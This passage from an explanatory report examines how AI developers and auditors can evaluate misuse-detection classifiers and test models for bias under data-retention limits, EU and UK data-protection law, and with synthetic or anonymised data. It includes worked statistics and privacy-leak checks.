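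Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could open flagged conversations and count the false alarms. Under PSP or EFS, only customers can do this routinely. OpenAI lets customers share content when they appeal against a decision, but appeals are a poor way to estimate the error rate because customers have little reason to appeal against an alert that caused them no trouble. If 600 of 1,000 alerts were wrong and customers successfully appealed against only 60, OpenAI would have confirmed false alarms in 6 per cent of cases, when the true rate was 60 per cent.

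It would be better for customers to mark each alert as right, wrong or uncertain and send the developer only that mark. The developer could then estimate how often its alerts are right without receiving any prompts. It would need to give clear instructions, since a bank and a software company might judge the same behaviour differently, and to check whether the customers who replied were typical. The marks would be worthless in the rare cases where the customer was the one misusing the model. Where Amazon or Google runs the safeguards, as they do for EFS on Amazon Bedrock and on Google's managed service, Anthropic would also need their cooperation.

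### Finding missed cases

Counting missed cases is harder, because nobody has a reason to open a conversation that the detector didn't flag. In the example, the detector misses ten misusers among almost ten million unflagged users. An evaluator who read the histories of 100,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would have about a 10% chance of finding even one of the ten. Random sampling would be impractical even with full access to the text. Anthropic's 30-day rule did not provide for it either, since staff could not read unflagged conversations by default.

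The evaluator would do better to read histories that scored just below the alert threshold, where missed cases are more likely. This requires both the scores and the text. Under PSP and EFS, a customer could do this only for its own users, and only if the provider gave it the scores.

Some missed cases are discovered elsewhere, for instance when police seize an attacker's computer. The evaluator can then check the account to find out why the detector failed, if the conversations still exist. They often won't, because victims may take months to discover a break-in and PSP's records expire after 30 days. It is less clear how long EFS records last. Anthropic did not specify the length of the rolling window in its announcement, and The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. If those policies differ, the same detector could work well for one customer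 and badly for another.

The most practical test uses no customer data. Testers can open their own accounts, act out invented cases of misuse over days or weeks, and count how many the system detects. If it caught 90 out of 100, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate for cases like these was between about 83 and 94 per cent. Like a canary test, this covers only what the testers thought to include, and real misusers may behave differently. The test also can't measure the false alarm rate, which depends on what honest customers do.

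### Rescoring old traffic with a better classifier

A developer that builds a better classifier will want to run it on old traffic to see what the previous one missed. This is impossible under ordinary ZDR because the developer no longer has the text.

PSP and EFS make some rescoring technically possible because automated systems can access the stored conversations. But PSP stores only the interactions that the classifier referred or the sampling policy selected. If the old classifier referred none of 29 related requests and the sampling policy kept one in 100, an average of 0.29 of those requests would be in storage, so the new classifier would usually have nothing to link.

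The developer would also struggle to interpret the result. Suppose the new classifier flagged 500 histories that the old one had passed. These could be missed cases or false alarms, and only someone who could read the histories would know which. New software also raises a question of trust, because customers agreed to let a particular system read their data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, includes software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges for such designs.

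Anthropic also cannot learn directly from its customers' cases, because it does not use EFS data to train classifiers. It can train on artificial examples, but Chen and colleagues found that a classifier can do well on those and still fail on real text. Consumer chats are another source, but a person asking for advice behaves differently from a company's agents running overnight.

### What the companies have published

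OpenAI's August preview, its developer documentation on data retention, and Anthropic's September announcement give no detection rates or false alarm rates. The companies' central claim is that customers can have the privacy of ZDR without losing effective monitoring. The design is plausible, but these documents include no measurements to support that claim. Anthropic also gave no measurements when it claimed earlier that it needed 30 days of data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the 30-day rule improved detection or how much of that improvement EFS preserves.

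Publishing such results is feasible. On 16 November OpenAI (2026) released a model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images that covers tests before and after deployment, precision, and performance across demographic groups. Images are easier to evaluate than misuse spread over many conversations, because each image can be judged by itself and people review those that OpenAI's systems flag. For misuse spread over many conversations, both companies could start by publishing results from tests on invented cases, broken down by type of misuse and by the number of requests before the first alert. They could withhold details that would help someone avoid detection, and no customer would have to reveal a conversation.

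## Using legal exceptions for bias testing and research

When an evaluation needs personal data, a company can look for a legal exception. EU law has one for finding and correcting bias, and several for scientific research. The bias exception lets a company record people's ethnicity for a test, but only if it shows the data to nobody else and deletes it soon afterwards. The research exceptions let companies store data longer and reuse it more widely, but much of what AI companies call safety research may not qualify.

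### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The rental platform needs an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR before it can record applicants' ethnicity. Explicit consent is one such exception, but *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) points out that organisations often cannot obtain valid consent because they hold too much power over the people they ask. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed the use of special category data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias in AI.

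The EU's AI Act filled part of this gap in 2024. Article 10(5) allowed such use by the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and essential services, but not dating apps. In September 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had concluded that the dating app Breeze could, and must, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum notes that Article 10(5) would not have let Breeze use the data it needed to do so.

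*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the exception in Article 10(5) with Article 4a. Article 4a has been in force since 27 July 2026, six days before the old exception would have taken effect on 2 August.

The new exception also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can come from how a deployer uses a system, and systems outside the high-risk list can also be biased. Breeze can now use the exception, and so can the rental platform, since ranking applicants for flats is not on the high-risk list, although scoring their creditworthiness would be.

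Article 4a allows everyone it newly covers to test for bias but does not require them to. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but the same regulation postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

On a narrow reading, Article 4a would also give high-risk providers, such as the maker of a hiring model, less freedom to test for bias than the newly covered organisations, such as a dating app. Van Bekkum read the old exception as covering only bias in the data used to develop a system, not bias in the finished model or in how people use it. Article 4a keeps that link to development data for high-risk providers but not for the newly covered organisations.

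The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The GDPR still applies to this work. The exclusion could even disadvantage companies that test models before release, because an activity outside the Act might also fall outside the Act's exception for bias testing. For high-risk providers, the preamble addresses this problem by stating that Article 4a should let them look for bias while they prepare to comply. It is not as clear about developers of unreleased chatbots.

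### What Article 4a requires

The company may use special category data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed requiring only necessity, but the Council and the Parliament both raised the standard, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In earlier cases, the EU's Court of Justice has rejected measures when less intrusive ones would have worked, and demanded precise limits on what a measure covers. Van Bekkum concludes that a company must define which bias it is looking for and choose the least intrusive way to find it. "Checking our model for bias" would therefore be too vague a purpose for the rental platform, while "measuring whether our model shortlists two ethnic groups at different rates" would be much better, especially if the platform also calculated how many applicants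 the test needs.

The company must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the bias test. The platform could explain why a test with invented applicants would not measure the same gap. Proxy labels would not avoid the problem, because a guessed ethnicity may itself be special category data. Even a company that plans to use synthetic records may need the exception, because it has to start from a sample of real records to make the synthetic ones representative.

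The security conditions are demanding but interfere little with an evaluation. The company must pseudonymise the data, limit its reuse by technical means, protect it with state-of-the-art security, and control and document who sees it. The platform could store the ethnicity answers under codes, apart from names and addresses, and let only two analysts link them to the rankings.

Two further conditions cause more trouble. The data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", and the company must delete the data after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

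Finally, the company must write down why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked. The record need not contain personal data, so the company can keep it after deleting the answers. A later evaluator could use a good record to learn what the first test measured and which alternatives the company rejected.

### The missing legal basis

Article 4a lifts the ban on special category data, but the GDPR also requires every use of personal data to have a legal basis under Article 6. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for correcting bias, because the AI Act requires high-risk providers to examine their data. The rental platform has no such duty, so it cannot rely on that reasoning. It is doubtful that high-risk providers can rely on it either until their postponed duty begins.

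The platform would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests instead. It would need to tell applicants about the test, and they could object. Van Bekkum warns that the data may become unrepresentative if too many people object. The platform should at least count the objections by outcome to see whether rejected applicants object more often.

### Repeating the test a year later

Suppose the platform finds that its model rejects one ethnic group more often, retrains the model and confirms that the gap has closed. It must then delete the ethnicity answers, even if it had set a two-year retention period in advance, because the earlier of the two deadlines applies. A company that corrects its model quickly therefore loses its evidence sooner. If the test finds no bias to correct, the deletion date depends on the retention period, which the company would have to keep short to satisfy strict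 necessity.

A year later, the platform wants to know whether the gap has returned in a new version of the model. Article 4a does not stop it from using the exception again with new applicants. Their answers will show the current gap, but they are an inefficient way to find out whether the model has changed.

In the earlier calculation, the platform needed about 6,500 people per group to detect a gap of two percentage points. Detecting a two-point change between two separate samples takes twice as many, or 13,000 per group in each year, because both estimates contain sampling error. If the platform still had last year's labelled applications, it could run the old and new versions on the same people, and only the decisions that changed would matter. If the new version changed 5 per cent of decisions in each group, the number of people needed per group would be about:

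n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,000

The two values of 0.05 are the approximate variances of the change in each group. Deletion therefore raises the number of people needed in each year's sample more than sixfold. The comparison on old applications has a weakness, since last year's applicants may differ from this year's, but it separates a change in the model from a change in who applies.

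The platform can still keep anonymous totals, its test code and any invented applicants. It may also keep the old applications without the ethnicity answers, if the ordinary storage limitation rules allow it. It could then run the new model on them and see which decisions changed, but it could not sort those changes by ethnic group. If it already has several candidate versions of the model, it should test them all before it deletes the ethnicity answers.

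### Letting an outsider repeat the test

A regulator or a tenants' group may want an independent auditor to check the result. The no-access condition rules out giving the auditor the file, even with codes in place of names. It also seems to rule out letting the auditor view the records on the platform's own computers, because viewing them is a form of access.

The auditor could instead write the analysis code, have the platform's staff run it and receive only totals that identify nobody. This would catch a mistake in the calculation, but the auditor would have to trust the platform's account of what went into the file, and so would not discover that it had left out a month of applications or attached the wrong ethnicity to some of them.

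It is unclear whether a firm that the platform hires counts as an "other party". The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes firms that process data on a company's behalf, but Article 4a is worded differently. If the condition excluded all such firms, the platform might not even be able to store the answers with a cloud provider, which lawmakers can hardly have intended. A hired auditor may therefore be allowed access to the answers. But an auditor who handles the data only on the platform's instructions is less independent than the tenants' group probably wanted.

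Van Bekkum thinks the condition prevents companies from building whole data-sharing platforms, but not from receiving data that another body, such as a national statistics office, has lawfully collected. Receiving that data would help a company run its own test, but would not let an outsider repeat it.

The condition has a good purpose, since every extra copy of the file adds to the risk of misuse. But it also means the public has to take the company's word for its most sensitive results.

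### Would consent work better?

The conditions of the Article 4a exception should not apply to a company that relies on explicit consent instead. The platform could ask applicants for permission to keep their ethnicity for two years and show it to a named auditor. It would have to decide to rely on consent before collecting anything, because it would still have to delete any answers it gathered under Article 4a.

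It is hard to ensure that consent is freely given, because someone who badly needs a flat may think refusing will count against them. Asking after the decision would reduce the pressure but could skew who answers. The better compromise is to ask before the decision, on a separate and clearly optional form whose answers never reach the landlord or the ranking model. People can withdraw their consent later, so a second test would lack some of the data.

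Relying on legitimate interests alone is not an alternative. It can satisfy Article 6, but it does not lift the ban in Article 9.

### Do AI agents need continuing tests?

Article 4a suits a model that stays the same between updates. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that it suits AI agents less well. An agent carries out long tasks with little supervision. One that manages a company's recruitment might filter candidates, choose tools to check their credentials and adjust its behaviour as it meets new kinds of job, so a test that finds it fair in January is weak evidence that its decisions will be fair in June.

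The exception is designed for a company that brings in sensitive data briefly, measures the bias and removes the data. Gardhouse and colleagues think companies have to keep detecting and correcting bias in an agent for as long as it is in use. They also argue that the AI Act's safeguards, such as pseudonymisation, are meant to be applied to a finite set of data before launch, while an agent may take in new personal data as it works, before anyone can replace the names.

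The deletion condition does not forbid a series of tests, each with its own sample and deletion date, but finding enough people would be difficult. In the earlier example, the platform had to request ethnicity data from about 700,000 users to detect a two-point gap, so monthly tests would require about 8.4 million requests a year. The tests would also face a legal obstacle, because Article 4a permits this use of data only "exceptionally", and collecting ethnicity data indefinitely hardly seems to qualify.

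A company could reduce the burden by testing only when something changes, such as the underlying model, the agent's tools or the country it operates in. These tests would miss gradual changes in an agent's behavior as it learns during use. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that ongoing testing of such agents would be very hard even if the law required it, so a longer retention period would solve only part of the problem.

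### What the GDPR allows for research

Scientific research gets more generous treatment. The GDPR relaxes four of its ordinary rules:

| Ordinary rule | What research allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | Reuse counts as compatible with the original purpose | Safeguards under Article 89 |
| Storage limitation, Article 5(1)(e) | Longer storage | The data serves only research, archiving or statistics |
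| Erasure requests, Article 17(3)(d) | The organisation can refuse | Deletion would probably prevent the research or seriously impair it |
| Ban on special category data, Article 9(2)(j) | Use without consent | An EU or national law permits it and protects the people concerned |

Article 89 limits all four. Researchers must have safeguards that ensure data minimization, and they must avoid identifying people if they can reach their goal without doing so. A team studying how chatbots affect users over a year could justify using a code to link each person's conversations, but it would struggle to justify keeping names.

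The research exception to erasure requests is less useful than it looks. A chatbot company could seldom claim that deleting one person's conversations would seriously impair a study of a million users, even though many such deletions together could badly bias the results. The company would have a better argument in a study of 19 people with severe delusions, where one deletion would remove about a twentieth of the evidence, but refusing a request from someone in that position would be hard to defend ethically.

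The provision on special category data depends on other laws, which differ between countries. In Germany, section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act permits the use of such data for research without consent if this is necessary for the research and the organisation's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. A team working in several countries may have to satisfy a different test in each.

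These provisions also do not give researchers access to data that a company collected under Article 4a. That article's conditions apply in addition to the GDPR, so a university could not obtain the rental platform's ethnicity file on the grounds that research is a compatible reuse.

### Does a company's safety work count as research?

The GDPR's binding text does not define scientific research. According to its preamble, the term should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research, so companies are not excluded from the research exceptions just for being companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, took a stricter view in a 2020 preliminary opinion, which said that research should follow the methods and ethical standards of its field and aim to increase society's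 knowledge and wellbeing instead of mainly serving private interests.

By that standard, a fairness check that the rental platform runs before each update and reports only to its managers is quality control. Scanning customers' accounts for cyberattacks is security work, even if the company's research department built the scanner. Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment in Claude conversations has a much stronger claim to being research, because it addressed a general question, explained its methods and published results unflattering to Anthropic's product.

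Many safety evaluations lie between these examples. A laboratory might investigate a new danger carefully, then keep the findings secret because they would help attackers. Secrecy may be responsible, but it makes it harder to show that the work adds to public knowledge. The laboratory could strengthen its position through how it conducts and reports the work, but not by calling the team "safety research". It could write a protocol before looking at the data, have an independent ethics board review it, and publish the method and a summary without the dangerous details.

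A company unsure whether its work counts as research should not rely on the research provisions for data it cannot replace. If a regulator later decided the work was ordinary product testing, the company would have kept the data too long and might have to delete it mid-study.

### Britain and California

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. A careful but unpublished company study could therefore qualify in Britain, while its status in the EU would be doubtful. The Act also lets people consent to an area of research when the organisation cannot yet specify every purpose. This would suit a long study of chatbot users in which researchers cannot predict their later research questions.

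For bias testing, an older British rule is more useful than Article 4a. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor whether groups receive equal treatment. It covers "keeping under review" whether equality exists, so it fits repeated tests far better. The organisation may not use the data to make decisions about particular people, and anyone can tell it in writing to stop using their data. Storage limitation still applies. But the rule has no blanket ban on access by others, so a British platform would have a better chance of bringing in an outside auditor.

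California has no general ban on collecting special category data, so its research exceptions mainly affect reuse and deletion. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business can refuse a deletion request if deletion would probably prevent or seriously impair "public or peer-reviewed" research and the consumer has given informed consent. An internal test that nobody outside the company will read does not qualify, nor does a study of old chat logs whose users never agreed to take part.

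California's definition of research also requires the work to be designed to contribute to public or scientific knowledge. A business that reuses records from its ordinary service for research must remove identifying details and guard against re-identification. This could make it hard to link one user's conversations over several months.

A separate exception lets a business keep data it needs to find and repair errors that impair a product's existing functions. This clearly covers a chatbot that crashes. It is less clear whether it covers a ranking model that runs smoothly but treats two groups unequally, so a company that relied on this exception to keep data for bias testing would be taking a risk.

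### The unfinished EU data omnibus

The EU may soon define research too. A proposed data omnibus would give the GDPR its first express definition of scientific research and make personal data easier to use for research, according to the Irish law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law.

The definition could also affect copyright. EU copyright law relies on the idea of research in its exceptions for text and data mining, but no EU law now defines research in its operative provisions, as Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*. A definition in the GDPR could become a reference point for those exceptions. That might matter to evaluators who want to copy and search a training corpus, because copyright is often a bigger obstacle for them than privacy.

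The Commission's version covers research that supports innovation, even if it also serves a commercial interest. Member states were wary at first, and an early draft removed the wider definition, a change that the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus*. The preamble of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) still stated that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose. The Council's draft also suggested judging research by whether its approach is methodical and systematic, accepted that it can take place in industry, and asked for it to be verifiable. At the request of several delegations, the Council presidency put forward a further proposal on research.

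Europe's data protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026, according to a Council of the EU paper. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position the member states agreed in October. The two sides cannot negotiate a final text until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

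Supporters and critics disagree about whether the changes go too far or not far enough. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the talks, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). More than 130 civil society groups and unions had attacked the Commission's original package as the EU's largest rollback of digital rights. Critics such as noyb are still unhappy with the October version, which would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest, subject to people's right to object. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains instead that the Council is retreating from simplification, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. Germany asked for easier rules for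 science and research, among other areas, in its *German comments* (2026) on an earlier draft.

The request most relevant to evaluators comes from research organisations. In late November, Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* welcomed the progress in the Council's text but called for a definition of research based on how people carry it out, not on what it might contribute to innovation. The statement also calls for the definition to include reproducibility research, which repeats a study to see whether the result holds. That would help an academic who wanted to check a company's safety findings without discovering anything new. The definition would not override the no-access condition in Article 4a, which is in a different law.

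An evaluator planning a study now should use the GDPR as it stands, because a future definition cannot make a retention period lawful today.

### Do the exceptions work in practice?

There is little evidence of how organisations use these exceptions. Article 10(5) never took effect, and Article 4a has been in force for just over four months, so regulators and courts have had almost no time to interpret it. There is also little evidence of how often ethics boards delay safety studies or company lawyers refuse them.

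Van Bekkum describes two Dutch cases that show why organisations might want an exception, though neither is an example of one being used. Breeze was under pressure to correct its algorithm but had no clear right to the data it needed. The agency that pays Dutch student grants used an algorithm to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents, based on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. Together, these factors could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The auditors lacked special category data, so they tested for bias against groups that discrimination law does not specifically protect. Van Bekkum thinks such a test can give a first impression, but it cannot show the effect on a particular ethnic group.

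The interviews by Andrus and colleagues suggest that changing the law may not be enough, because companies generally avoided collecting data on race even though few interviewees thought the GDPR forbade it. Article 4a gives company lawyers a clearer answer, but they have to check six conditions for a test that most companies have no duty to run. A cautious lawyer could still reasonably advise against the test, particularly if it might produce evidence of discrimination.

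Regulators could find out whether companies are using the exception, because every company that relies on Article 4a has to record its reasons, and data protection authorities can ask to see those records. Counting the records would show how many bias tests the new rule has made possible, and reading them would show which alternatives companies had tried first.

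## Replacing real records with synthetic or anonymised ones

When no legal exception lets an evaluator see the real records, a company may offer a substitute. It could release totals with random noise added, records with some columns removed, or synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones). In chatbot tests, language models can simulate users. A substitute preserves only what its makers built into it, so an evaluator has to check whether that includes the harm being tested for.

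### Making synthetic records

The rental platform could make synthetic applicants with a method that Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, describe:

1. Choose which patterns to keep. The method counts the values in every column and in some pairs of columns, such as job type and income.
2. Take those counts from the real records, adding random noise to protect individuals.
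3. Fit a statistical model to the counts and draw invented applicants from it.

The platform would then check that the invented applicants resemble the real ones as a group and that none of them identifies a real person.

The method is circular because someone must hold the real records, including everyone's ethnicity, to do the counting. If the platform never recorded ethnicity, a generator trained on its files cannot supply it. Yuan and Wang suggest that the auditor receive the real data, make a synthetic copy immediately and discard the original. That limits how long the auditor holds sensitive records, but the platform probably could not share data it collected under Article 4a with the auditor, even briefly.

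The copy also keeps only the patterns that the generator learned. Counting every combination of columns would take far too much computation, so Yuan and Wang's generator keeps a tree of the strongest links between pairs of columns. Suppose it links ethnicity to neighbourhood and neighbourhood to rejection, but doesn't link ethnicity to rejection directly. If each column has two values, the correlations along this chain multiply. If both correlations are 0.4, the copy will show a correlation of 0.16 between ethnicity and rejection, even if the correlation in the real records is 0.3.

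### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy is a guarantee, achieved with random noise, that one person's data barely changes a published result. Let D and D′ be datasets that are identical except that one of them includes an extra person. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, give the standard definition, which must hold for every set S of possible results:

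P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

A smaller privacy parameter, ε, means stronger protection. The other term, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions and can be zero. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, one person's presence in the data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, since e^0.5 ≈ 1.65.

Suppose the platform wants to publish how many applicants from each ethnic group its model shortlisted. One applicant can change a count by at most one, so the platform can meet the definition by adding noise to each count from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. This noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 people, whatever the size of the group.

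The table shows how that affects a shortlisting rate of 20 per cent, assuming the platform publishes each group's exact size. Sampling error comes from chance differences in who applied. All errors are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Group size | Sampling error | Error from privacy noise | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

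The noise makes no practical difference in the group of 5,000, but in the group of 50 it adds as much error as sampling does. Small groups, which are often the reason for the audit, therefore lose the most accuracy.

Publishing more tables about the same people requires more noise in each table. To publish ten under a total ε of 0.5, the platform could give each an ε of 0.05, which would raise the noise to about 28 people per count, enough to hide almost any disparity in a group of 50. Counts for groups that don't overlap can each use the full ε, because each person affects only one count.

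### Comparing the substitutes

Noisy totals still do less damage to a fairness test than most alternatives. Zaccour and colleagues compared several substitutes in their simulated audits, which used records of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. They gave the simulated auditors three levels of access:

- only tables of the model's correct and incorrect predictions for each racial group
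- individual records, with the model's predictions or the ability to query the model
- individual records but no access to the model, so that the auditor had to train a replica.

The racial gaps in both models were fairly small, so the researchers also created versions with large gaps by moving 95 per cent of the people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group. They audited each version with the full data to get a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap, then degraded the data and checked how many of the new estimates fell within that interval. The ranges below cover both datasets and both sizes of gap. Except for the noisy tables, the results are for auditors who had the model's predictions or could query it.

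| What the auditor received | Estimates within the full audit's interval |
|---|---|
| Noisy tables, ε = 0.5 | 100% |
| Noisy tables, ε = 0.05 | 63–99% |
| A random 30 per cent of the records | 64–72% |
| Records without the least important column | 12–93% |
| Records missing 5 per cent of the disadvantaged group's values in the five most important columns | Under 1% to 73% |
| Synthetic records from three generators | Under 1% to 7% |

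The noisy tables worked this well because they covered thousands of people. Auditors with a sample of 1,000 needed an ε of about 0.5 or more for reliable results, whereas 0.05 was enough with more than 5,000. Auditors who trained a replica did about as well as the others on samples of the same size. But they had to set aside most of their records for training, so in the parole case they would have needed about 160 per cent more data to match the full audit closely.

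Auditors with complete records and a reasonable sample usually reached the right conclusion even when their estimates fell outside the interval. The synthetic records were worse because they understated every real gap. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, made treatment look nearly equal whether the true gap was small or large. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness evaluations.

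The large gaps in this study were artificial and may be harder for a generator to learn than real disparities. But the synthetic records also reflected the original, smaller gaps poorly.

An evaluator who knows the question in advance should therefore ask for noisy tables. Synthetic records can answer an unplanned question only if the generator happened to keep the relevant pattern, although they appeal to evaluators because they seem able to answer such questions.

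### When a synthetic copy hides the gap

Yuan and Wang are more optimistic, although some of their own results are evidence against this view. They tested a model that predicts from American census data whether someone has a high income. The shares of men and women it predicted to be high earners differed by 19.3 percentage points in the real data but by only 1.1 points in the synthetic data. They averaged the results from 100 synthetic datasets, so an unlucky draw can't explain the difference. In a dataset on reoffending, the gap between men and women shrank from 13.1 points to 8.1.

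The researchers call the synthetic data a good approximation because the average error across six fairness measures was below 0.1 for every model. That test is too easy because most of the real gaps were also small. For four of the five models, synthetic data showing no gaps at all would have passed. The synthetic data became more accurate when the researchers set the generator to keep the direct link between sex and the real outcome, so evaluators should insist on that step.

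Synthetic data can also represent some groups less accurately than others. Andrey and colleagues tested several generators on nearly 490,000 census records from five American states. The records covered about ten times as many white people as Black people. They compared the real and synthetic tables for every pair of columns. With the best generator and an ε of 1, making the tables match would have meant moving about 3 per cent of white people's records to a different cell, compared with almost 9 per cent of Black people's.

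Privacy noise was not the main cause, because the figures were about 3 and 12 per cent even without it. Fitting a separate generator to each group without noise cut the error for Black people to about 3 per cent, but at an ε of 1 the error stayed above 8 per cent. Separate generators can help a minority, but strong privacy protection removes most of the benefit.

### Joining two incomplete datasets

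If nobody holds complete records, an evaluator might be able to combine two partial sources. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that knows its customers' occupations and loan outcomes but not their race, and a census that records occupation and race. The paper uses the shared column, occupation, to create synthetic customers with all three details.

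The simplest versions of this method assume that, among people with the same occupation, race is unrelated to everything else in the bank's file. Suppose the rental platform made that assumption about job type and ethnicity, for two groups of equal size:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with salaried jobs | 40% | 60% |
| Rejection rate, salaried | 20% | 10% |
| Rejection rate, casual work | 40% | 30% |
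| **True overall rejection rate** | 32% | 18% |
| **Rate in the synthetic records** | 27.2% | 22.8% |

The synthetic records give both groups the same rejection rate within each job type, 14 per cent for salaried applicants and 36 per cent for casual workers. The gap between the groups' overall rejection rates shrinks from the true 14 percentage points to 4.4, which is the part due to their different mix of job types. The method hides any unequal treatment of people with the same type of job.

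Ramineni and colleagues got much better results than this on three standard datasets. In the census data, for example, one measure of racial disparity differed by only 0.003 between real and synthetic records. But they made their two sources by splitting the columns of a single dataset, so both described the same population, whereas applicants to a rental platform may differ from the people in a census. The researchers suggest that future work calculate every result consistent with the two sources and report the range, which would show the uncertainty better than a single figure.

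### Synthetic images of rare groups

Synthetic test sets look more promising in medical imaging, where researchers want to know how accurate a classifier is for groups with few patients. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues trained an image generator to produce chest scans of patients of a given sex and age, with or without COVID-19. They estimated a classifier's accuracy for each group twice, once from the synthetic scans and once from a small set of real ones, and compared both estimates with results from a much larger real set.

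For groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real set, the synthetic scans gave an average error of 0.081 on an accuracy score where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.183 for the real scans. For larger groups, the synthetic scans had the larger error, at 0.178 compared with 0.070. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports the same pattern. Synthetic images cut the error from 0.074 to 0.023 on the nine rarest groups, which had only 6 to 47 real images each, but raised it from 0.010 to 0.038 on the nine largest.

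These generators take the patient's group as an input, so they are less likely to lose it than a generator that keeps only the strongest links. They can also use what they learn from common groups to generate records for rare ones, which helps if the disease looks similar in both.

However, the comparison in Ibrahim and colleagues' study is biased towards the synthetic scans. They trained the generator on 62,829 real images, then included most of those images in the large set they treated as the correct answer. A hospital with only the small real set could not have trained the same generator. The study suggests that an organisation with many scans could help one with few by sharing a generator, but it does not show that an evaluator can make up for missing data by generating more.

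### Checking for leaks

Synthetic records can still reveal information about real people. *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler et al., 2022) found that synthetic data either failed to stop privacy attacks or lost much of its usefulness. It offered no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation methods, and its effects were harder to predict.

Many companies and researchers check for leaks by measuring the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes a version that also uses real records held back from the generator. If the synthetic records are much closer to the training records than to those held back, information has leaked.

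*The DCR Delusion* (2025) shows that this check can miss serious leaks. Suppose only one real applicant has ever rented from a certain landlord, and a synthetic applicant has the same landlord but a different age, job and income. The two records are far apart, yet the landlord's name shows that the real applicant was in the data. The paper recommends membership inference instead.

Evaluators should run that test on unusual people as well as typical ones. *ReMIA* (2026) describes choosing a target by finding the record whose nearest neighbours are furthest away on average. The records of people in small groups will often be among the most isolated, so the applicants whom the audit most needs to represent accurately may also be the easiest to expose.

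Removing columns from real records does not reliably anonymise them either, as Ganesh and colleagues found when they attacked trimmed datasets. Their re-identification test is easy to reuse. For each person in an outside dataset, the tester ranks the trimmed records by how well they match, divides 1 by the rank of the person's true record, and then averages the results across people. An average near 1 means an attacker could identify almost everyone. If three people's records rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.53.

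### Language models that play users

A study of chatbot users normally needs their conversations, but an evaluator can have a second language model play the user. The evaluator can then run thousands of conversations without collecting any personal data.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic such users are. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, all dealing with the same AI agent. The simulated customers differed from the people in several ways:

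- **Style:** People wrote short messages in 29 per cent of their turns, while the model GPT-4o did so in 1 per cent. It was polite in 49 per cent of turns, compared with 15.3 per cent for people.
- **Information:** Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once. People often left some out, so the agent had to ask.
- **Reaction to problems:** People complained and made accusations. Simulated customers more often changed the subject politely.

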